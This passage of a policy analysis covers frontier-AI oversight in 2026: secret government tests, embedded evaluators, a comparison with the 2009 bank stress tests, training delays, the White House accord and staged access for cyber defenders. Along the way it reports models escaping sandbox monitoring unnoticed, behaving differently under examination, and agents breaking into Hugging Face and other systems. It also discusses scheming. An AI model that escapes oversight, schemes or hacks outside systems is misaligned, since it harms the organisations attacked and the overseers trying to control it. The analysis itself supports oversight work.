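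The government has good reasons to keep some of the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks, deliberately or not, and its score would then reveal little about its ability. A company that knew the precise threshold could keep its model just below it. Some tasks may rely on real software flaws that nobody has repaired, or reveal what the NSA can do. Access to several companies' unreleased models also makes the government an attractive target, a danger that the Congressional Research Service raises about the order as a whole.

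But these reasons apply only to the tasks and thresholds, and the rules can be public. Tech Policy Press contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where government decisions involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually examine. The White House could publish who takes part, what kinds of ability the agencies test, how long each review took and how a developer can dispute a result, without helping anyone pass or attack the test. This would especially help small developers, which may have only days to decide whether the process applies to their models.

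### Evaluators who are already inside

Embedded evaluators avoid much of the initial delay because they have already agreed terms, passed security checks and learned the company's systems. On 15 October 2026, about a month after its pledge, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access resembling an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks.

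OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, each with a different subject. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them far less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication and redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
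| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Independent publication, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
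| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one, and their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Assessors' access to employees may matter as much as their access to models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns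 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee with a serious concern might well keep quiet under those rules. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The restriction on internal models is more worrying, since a transformative deployment may be internal. Transluce could find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI uses for research and be unable to tell the public. But the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can reveal which access requests the company refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, although the company covers the computing costs and approves the staff. A government that wanted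 to learn of such a problem in time could ask that the unredacted report also go to one named official.

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may come to see things as its staff do, though fixed terms, rotating evaluators and using more than one organisation would reduce that risk. A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement. Still, a modest team already inside the company seems much more useful in an emergency than an excellent team still negotiating with the company's lawyers. If the Transluce pilot starts on time, Transluce's staff should already know OpenAI's systems when they begin the fuller assessment that both sides intend for early 2027.

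### The bank stress tests of 2009

In early 2009, American bank regulators had to judge several powerful companies in a few months with incomplete information. The housing market had collapsed, and investors did not know which large banks had enough capital to survive their losses. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. On 10 February the Treasury announced that regulators would test the 19 largest bank holding companies, which each had more than $100 billion in assets and together held about two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system.

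| Date in 2009 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The Treasury announces the tests |
| 25 February | Regulators publish the scenarios and begin |
| 24 April | The Federal Reserve explains its method |
| 7 May | Regulators publish results for each bank |
| 8 June | Banks with a shortfall submit plans |
| 9 November | Deadline for raising the capital |

Every bank had to estimate its losses and earnings for two years under the same two scenarios. One followed the consensus forecast of the time, and the other assumed a deeper recession in which unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts then compared the banks' estimates with one another and with their own models, and adjusted those that looked too optimistic.

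The central calculation was how much common equity, the strongest form of capital, a bank would have to raise. A bank might have $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $50 billion of common equity. If it would lose $60 billion in the bad scenario and could cover $35 billion of that from earnings and reserves, it would have $25 billion of common equity left. Regulators wanted at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, or $40 billion, so this bank would have to raise $15 billion.

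The tests finished 71 days after the scenarios were published. They projected losses of about $600 billion across the 19 banks in the bad scenario and found that ten banks needed to raise a total of $74.6 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of that. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not find it elsewhere, using money Congress had approved the previous October. By November nine of the ten had raised enough without new help from the Treasury. The tenth, GMAC, formerly the finance arm of General Motors, took more Treasury money.

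The regulators improvised the scenarios and the common measure, but they already had legal authority over the banks, a right to their data, and examiners who knew the banks, and the money was in place. An AI evaluator starting from nothing should therefore not expect to match their 71 days.

The tests had weaknesses. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in the tests' severe scenario. The Wall Street Journal reported that banks had bargained hard over the results and that Citigroup's shortfall had fallen from about $35 billion in an early version to $5.5 billion. The effect of the tests is also difficult to separate from that of the Federal Reserve's other measures, and share prices had begun to recover in March, before the results came out. But investors supplied capital to banks they had avoided a few months earlier, which suggests they believed the results.

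### Which features carry over to AI

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model may behave differently when it is being examined. AI also has no equivalent of the capital ratio, so a regulator could not combine a model's hacking ability, alignment and effect on research into a single shortfall in dollars. Three features of the 2009 bank stress tests would still help.

Common tests would let officials compare companies. OpenAI's four assessors are examining four different subjects, and METR's work at Anthropic will not show which company's models are safer. AISI is better placed to make such comparisons. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 advanced systems over two years, and its sandbox experiment gave models from different developers the same task. A short list of common tests, run in the same way on every new frontier model, would also save testers time in choosing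 which threats to examine. They would still need a few days to look for dangers specific to each model, since a company can prepare for a test it knows is coming.

The 2009 results were useful to investors because they named the banks. In AISI's sandbox experiment, the newest model had a 32% rate of unnoticed escapes, but AISI identified it only by a code name, DERWENT, so its future customers cannot use that figure to decide whether to give the model access to their systems. Testers may have to accept secrecy in order to test a model before its release, but they could agree with the developer to publish the name and result on the day of release. They can leave out the details that would help an attacker.

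The public money made it safer for regulators to fail a weak bank. Without it, announcing the failure might have caused a run, and regulators would have been tempted to pass the bank. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and found a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue. Those tests also had common scenarios and published results, but the scenarios were too mild, and several governments had little money to cover the shortfalls a harsher test might have found.

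Money will not repair a dangerous model in the same way, so the remedy for AI has to be different. It could be a release with the risky ability restricted, as OpenAI chose for Astra, more time for security work, or an end to some internal uses. Whether anyone can legally force a developer to accept one of these remedies is a separate question, but the developer and testers can agree before testing starts which result leads to which remedy and who has to carry it out. Testers may find it easier to report a bad result if they know it leads to a restricted launch than if the only alternative to a normal launch is cancelling it.

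## Delaying the deployment and using the time gained

A developer that learns of a serious problem shortly before a deployment can delay and use the time to fix it. AI companies did this several times in 2026, but they delayed different steps, and delaying one step can still let the dangerous one go ahead.

### What each delay postpones

A new model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which it learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Further training then makes it useful. After that, the developer's staff can use it for ordinary work or for research into better models, and customers may get it later. The developer can delay any of these steps while the others continue.

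| What the developer delays | What this postpones | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The existence of the model, and so its theft, misuse or escape | Use and improvement of existing models |
| All internal use | Harm the model might do while working for staff | Isolated testing, though thieves could still copy the weights |
| Use for AI research | The model's contribution to its successors | Other internal work, including safety research, and public release |
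| Public release | Misuse by customers, and most effects on the economy | Every internal use |

Outsiders hear most about public release. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, and OpenAI delayed Astra in the summer. Delaying release protects people from misuse by customers, but it does little about a model whose main effect is to speed up AI research, because the developer can keep using it. This was the case with Anthropic's Model 2 in August.

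Delaying a model's training protects against more than delaying its use, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026). But if a warning concerns a model that is already trained, the developer has to delay its use instead.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

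Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to observe a similar period, which would last 60 to 90 days at first and could be lengthened by a qualified agency. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

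News reports described the announcement differently. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote about the training run. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz mentions both. An official who hears only that a company has "delayed its model" should ask which step it has delayed and what its staff are still doing with the model.

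Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days earlier. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of the coverage, puts the day's rise at 15.9%. The rise suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, although a share price can rise for many reasons.

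Some readers suspected that the delay was partly for show. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The METR staff working inside Anthropic may be better able to find out, since they could ask whether the company had scheduled a run for November and what its computers did instead.

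### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of these steps. Lifland, who works there, reports how long each would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Step | What the model assumes | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
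| 60 to 90 days' wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days' wait | It continues for as long as AI is speeding up its own development | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

For the six-week pretraining delay, Lifland gives a single figure, which is that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later.

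All of these are medians, and Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The group thinks its pretraining figure is probably slightly too low. The assumptions about the longer wait are also generous. Congress is unlikely to pass a law by January, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait.

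A calculation much cruder than the group's model shows how short waits add up. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. A company that waits W days, working with the old model in the meantime, loses W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress. If the new model would double the pace, a 14-day wait delays progress by 7 days, and four such waits delay it by 28. With a speedup of only 10%, the same 14-day wait delays progress by little more than a day. Waiting periods therefore gain the most time when AI is already doing much of the research, which helps explain why they postpone the later milestone by more.

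The pretraining delay has such a small effect because most other research continues. Staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, and those models still write code. The computers reserved for the training run can be used for all of this. When pretraining starts in January, researchers can apply what they have learned since November, so the new model may arrive six weeks late but be somewhat better than it would have been without the delay. The delay happens only once, while a waiting period recurs with every important model. If Anthropic gave the spare computing power to safety work instead of capability research, the delay would probably have a larger effect.

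Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial for one product's launch date, but if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days in the race to automate research.

### Why six weeks may still help security

A company cannot recall weights that somebody has copied, so its defences need to be ready before the weights are worth stealing. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each month of copying a finished model under the old defences and a 0.5% chance under the new ones. Six weeks under the old defences rather than the new ones then adds about two percentage points to the risk of theft. Finishing the defences first avoids that added risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later as a result, so their arrival date is a poor measure of a security delay's value.

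Anthropic could have made some of its security improvements during the run, since half-trained weights are worth little. But engineers can change a computer cluster more easily before a long run occupies it, and any alignment work that depends on the pretraining data has to come before pretraining. The benefit depends on whether the work is finished by January, so the promise to extend the delay matters more than the six weeks. Anthropic could make that promise easier to judge by publishing what has to be in place before training starts.

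A waiting period also gives testers time with a finished model. A 14-day wait would cover less than half of the 30-day testing plan described earlier. A 60-day wait would cover the whole plan and leave a month for repairs. A study as long as METR's, at 11 weeks, would fit only near the top of the proposed range.

### A plan for a three-month delay

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, published a plan for almost this situation. He imagined a company that expected by 2027 to build AI that could replace its best researchers, and that would accept a delay of at most three months. At a minimum, the company had to protect its model weights and research secrets from theft, and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

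Hobbhahn sorted the work by urgency. The essential work was model reasoning that people can read, close monitoring, ways to use even a hostile model safely, evaluations, security and research on scheming. Better alignment training, basic research, openness about safety plans and a stronger safety culture came second. Hobbhahn deliberately assumed that alignment research would produce no breakthroughs and that no company would stop racing.

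Readable reasoning was at the top of Hobbhahn's list, but the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 findings suggest that companies can rely on it less with each generation of models. The plan already covers this case. A company in that position would rely mainly on methods that work even when nobody can read the model's reasoning. The plan's advice to put the most sensitive monitoring on agents inside the company looks even better after the Hugging Face break-in. Its assumption about racing was slightly too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays of weeks.

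### What a developer can finish

A large developer with six weeks could complete most of the work in this table. The times are rough estimates for a developer that already has the people and tools.

| Task | Time | How the company knows it has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the weights | 1 to 4 weeks | Few people and programs can read them, and nobody can copy them alone |
| Strengthen safeguards against misuse | 3 to 6 weeks | Outsiders have attacked the safeguards, and staff have repaired the worst gaps |
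| Write release criteria | 1 week | Everyone involved knows which results stop a release and who decides |
| Rehearse a rollback | 1 to 2 weeks | Staff have gone back to the previous model within a set time |
| Move people and computing power to safety | Days to move, weeks for people to become useful | Each team has a project that can end before the deadline |

Restricting access to the weights should come first, because theft is the hardest failure to undo. Many employees need to use a model but very few need to copy it, so the company can cancel unnecessary permissions, require two people to approve any transfer and limit how much data leaves its servers. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and only 100 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief needs 20 days to get them out, which gives the security team time to notice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants developers to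 protect against their own insiders and test their defences regularly. Hobbhahn suggested giving a company's security staff each new model about three months before outsiders get it, so that they could use it to attack the company's own systems and fix the weaknesses they find.

Safeguards against misuse will still have gaps after six weeks, as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks suggest. But more work can make an attack slower and easier to spot, which may deter a casual attacker.

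Release criteria take the least effort of any item on the list, and companies should write them before the test results arrive. A manager who has already seen a disappointing result and knows the launch date will find it easy to argue that the result is good enough.

Companies need to rehearse a rollback because they depend on their own models. At a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code, suddenly withdrawing a model could disrupt work throughout the company, and managers might hesitate to order it. A rehearsal shows which tools stop working with the older model and which passwords and permissions the company has to cancel to stop the newer model's agents.

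Delaying a training run frees plenty of computing power, which the company can move to safety work at once, though moving people takes longer. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. These researchers already know the models, so they could probably be useful within weeks if they join existing projects.

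### What six weeks cannot do

No developer can make itself secure against the most capable states in six weeks. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Hobbhahn set the fourth as the minimum. The fifth is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and Hobbhahn thought companies probably could not carry out all of its recommendations within two or three years. Until they do, a government should plan on the assumption that a determined state could copy the weights.

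Six weeks is also too short to develop new alignment methods, though it is long enough to find and repair a known fault, such as a training task that rewards cheating, or to apply an existing method more carefully. Hobbhahn considered it too risky to depend on basic research even over two or three years. Lifland does not think the field is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI researchers.

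That help could nevertheless make a short wait more valuable. In Anthropic's experiment, the new model cannot work on capabilities for 14 days but can work on safety. If it doubles the pace of safety research, those 14 days produce as much as 28 did before. Hobbhahn imagined an AI that could do 100 years of safety research in less than a year, and at that pace 14 days would produce nearly four years' worth. METR estimated a far smaller speed-up for Anthropic's capabilities research. A company also has to trust the model enough to believe its results, and two weeks may be too short to establish that trust.

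### How far to slow down

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. Under the proposed law, the government could block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outrun their safety measures.

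Lifland and the AI Futures Project support the waiting period but want a longer one, and they agree that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But they think making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The group also prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because regulators could measure it, whereas experts will dispute whether a model is safe enough.

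Much of this disagreement is about how long safety work will take. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every week of delay shortened that lead by a week, the companies could take between four and eight delays of six weeks before China caught up. That is enough for the modest slowdown Amodei wants. If safety work takes years, the lead is far too short, and only an agreement that includes China would give enough time. If the United States paused first, it would use up its lead before it knew whether China would agree. But China has little reason to trust a proposal from a country that is still racing.

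Other critics doubt Anthropic's strategy itself. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens. But Anthropic also competes to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and he considers even its best practices far from adequate. In coverage collected by Semblen, Andrew Yoon of CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call to ban superintelligent AI.

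David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacks the plan from the other side. In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. Sacks also said that Anthropic's draft legislation set a lower threshold for a frontier model than Amodei's essay implied. A lower threshold would bring more companies under the rules.

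The objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Mandatory audits and outside evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the secret American testing framework has already shown that large developers can see draft rules before small ones do. But a waiting period applies to significantly more capable models, so it falls mainly on the leading companies and gives the others time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to propose one.

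Many of these arguments involve a fear of losing ground to rivals. Semblen reports that Germany's digital minister responded to the essay by saying that Europe was still catching up and should not slow down to its own disadvantage. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the companies' version, arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60% chance when a rival does, the careful company should not stop alone.

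A short delay can be worthwhile on the same numbers. Suppose six weeks of safety work would raise the careful company's 80% to 82%. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that it makes the company lose its lead is below about 9%. If Lifland is right that a pretraining delay sets a company back only a few days, that condition is probably easy to meet. A 90-day wait that rivals did not share would be much riskier, which may be why Anthropic is trying 14 days alone and proposing the longer period for everyone. This reasoning assumes that the careful company is safer than its rivals, which critics of Anthropic may not accept.

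### What the letter and the accord commit anyone to

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines among the signatories. The employees argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

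The letter's signatories ask the government to help create the means of slowing down, but they do not commit to using them. The letter does show that senior scientists at competing companies share the concern, so a government that wanted to propose a joint delay would know whom to contact.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came two months later. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which requires four layers of controls and audits:

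- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might later make sense. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

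None of the four layers requires a company to delay a deployment. If an auditor reported that the controls had failed, the board's committee would have to make sure the company fixed them, but the company could keep using the model in the meantime. A company that falsely told its customers it had an auditor might face a claim under ordinary consumer law, but the claim would probably take longer than the weeks available. Whether a government can compel a delay depends on other laws.

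The accord could still be useful if the companies carry it out. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. This was months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee received them directly. An official who learns of a coming deployment can ask each signatory for the names of its auditor and committee members. A company that cannot supply them has probably not set up the outside audit or the board oversight.

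## Giving defenders a head start

A developer that delays a release can give the model to selected users, such as the people who protect critical systems, before others get it. This is called staged access. The developer can also keep the model to itself and send defenders only the model's findings. Giving defenders a head start works well against hacking because later attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have properly repaired.

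### How much time defenders gain

The head start lasts from when defenders get the model until attackers have an equally good one. In that time, someone has to find each flaw in a piece of software, its developers have to write a patch to fix it, and everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. The gain is the head start minus the time these three steps take.

Suppose the head start is 60 days, finding a flaw takes 10 days and writing the patch takes 20. That leaves 30 days for installation. If 40% of the operators who still lack the patch install it each month, only 40% are safe from that flaw on day 60. The share passes 95% around day 210, five months after attackers have caught up.

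| Change to the example | Days left for installation | Operators protected when the head start ends |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 40% |
| Finding the flaw takes no time | 40 | 49% |
| Writing the patch takes 50 days | 0 | 0% |
| 70% of remaining operators install each month | 30 | 70% |
| The head start lasts 120 days | 90 | 78% |

Even a model that found flaws instantly would protect only another 9% of operators. Installing patches faster protects far more, and a slow patch can cancel the whole benefit of finding flaws sooner.

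The example also overstates the defenders' advantage, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack (an exploit) within minutes. The head start on the flaw in the example may therefore end on day 30, when the patch comes out. Operators also need protection that does not depend on any single patch, such as stricter network settings, a second login step and good records of who did what.

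### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

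Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

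In an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

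On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for such a release.

The length of the head start therefore depends on whether the safeguards worked. If they did, it lasted until a rival released a comparable model without safeguards, and Anthropic expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If attackers could get around the safeguards, the head start lasted about two months, plus the weeks of private use before April. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, and Glasswing members have moved to one of these.

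### Far more flaws than patches

Anthropic itself also used its models to search open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, and Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the figures from May.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

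Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers may decide that others are not worth fixing, and they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals were lower than October's because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. However, a patch counts as soon as maintainers publish it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

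In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, shorter than in the example above. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had patches. If the average covers only those 75, the true average is much longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

Companies moved much faster when repairing their own code, which they could do without first getting an overworked volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

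### How much the restricted model added

Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only if the model can do something that attackers' tools cannot. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Mozilla's result suggests that Mythos is better at finding flaws, but a single company's count can also rise because its staff searched harder or used better tools.

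Severity ratings are another weak point. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity, who works for a security company, also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but its detailed list showed 202.

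The restriction still seems justified. If ordinary models can already find many of the same flaws, an attacker's main difficulty is turning them into working attacks, which is where Mythos was furthest ahead. Defenders can use the same ability to show which flaws are dangerous and repair those first. But if ordinary models can find many of these flaws, organisations outside the programme could have started searching their own code in April with models they already had, without waiting for Mythos.

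### Installing the repair: Log4j

The Log4j emergency of December 2021 shows how much longer installing a patch can take than writing one. Log4j is a free program that records what other software does, and thousands of products contain it. On 24 November, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a flaw that could let an attacker take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a short piece of text. The volunteers who maintained Log4j had a patch out by 10 December, about 16 days later, but had to issue more that month.

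On 17 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Emergency Directive 22-02. It gave federal civilian agencies six days to find their affected internet-facing systems and patch, protect or disconnect them, and another five days to report what they had done. CISA already had the power to give such orders, but it improvised a public list of affected products, to which outsiders contributed.

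The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, examined the response in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Many organisations did not know which of their products contained the program. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 18 people.

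The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so slow patching did not lead to the disaster many had feared. This is only partly reassuring, because the attackers of 2021 needed more skill and time than attackers with a Mythos-class model would. Operators who have a current list of the software they run can skip the slowest part of the search for vulnerable software, and making that list is a no-regret action.

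CISA has since shortened its deadlines. In 2026 it ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the system faces the public, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, whether the attack gives control of the system, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. One reason CISA gave is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The order does not bind private hospitals, banks or power companies.

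### The American clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which also created the 30-day government preview of new models, required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches are most urgent. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports.

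Gold Eagle launched 42 days after the order, partly because the government built on an existing platform called VINCE. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle sorts reports from AI tools and passes some of them to VINCE. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020 and has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988.

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August doubted the centre could cope. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said the centre lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". Alex Stamos, another security executive, argued that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the government should rebuild that agency instead of starting again under the Treasury.

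Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, saw a useful role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The figures from Glasswing support his view, since defenders already have more findings than they can handle. The government also knows things that maintainers do not, such as which industries foreign hackers are currently attacking. Gold Eagle would probably do more good by picking the hundred most urgent patches each month and helping hospitals and utilities install them than by confirming thousands of new flaws.

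Companies also need to know what will happen to the information they share. K&L Gates noted that, at the end of July, the government had published no guidance on taking part or on confidentiality, and that the main law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September. Other schemes already exist. IBM and Red Hat jointly run one, and the Linux Foundation and Chainguard each run their own. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes a Californian programme announced in August. A maintainer may receive the same report through several of these channels, which is one of the problems a clearinghouse is supposed to solve.

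### Choosing the trusted partners

The executive order also lets developers and the government jointly select the trusted partners who get early access. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no criteria exist for this status, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

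Anthropic's choice of launch partners raises a similar question because they included two of its investors, Amazon and Google. Both run software that a huge number of people depend on, so they would meet almost any sensible selection criteria, but a smaller company that Anthropic left out cannot tell why.

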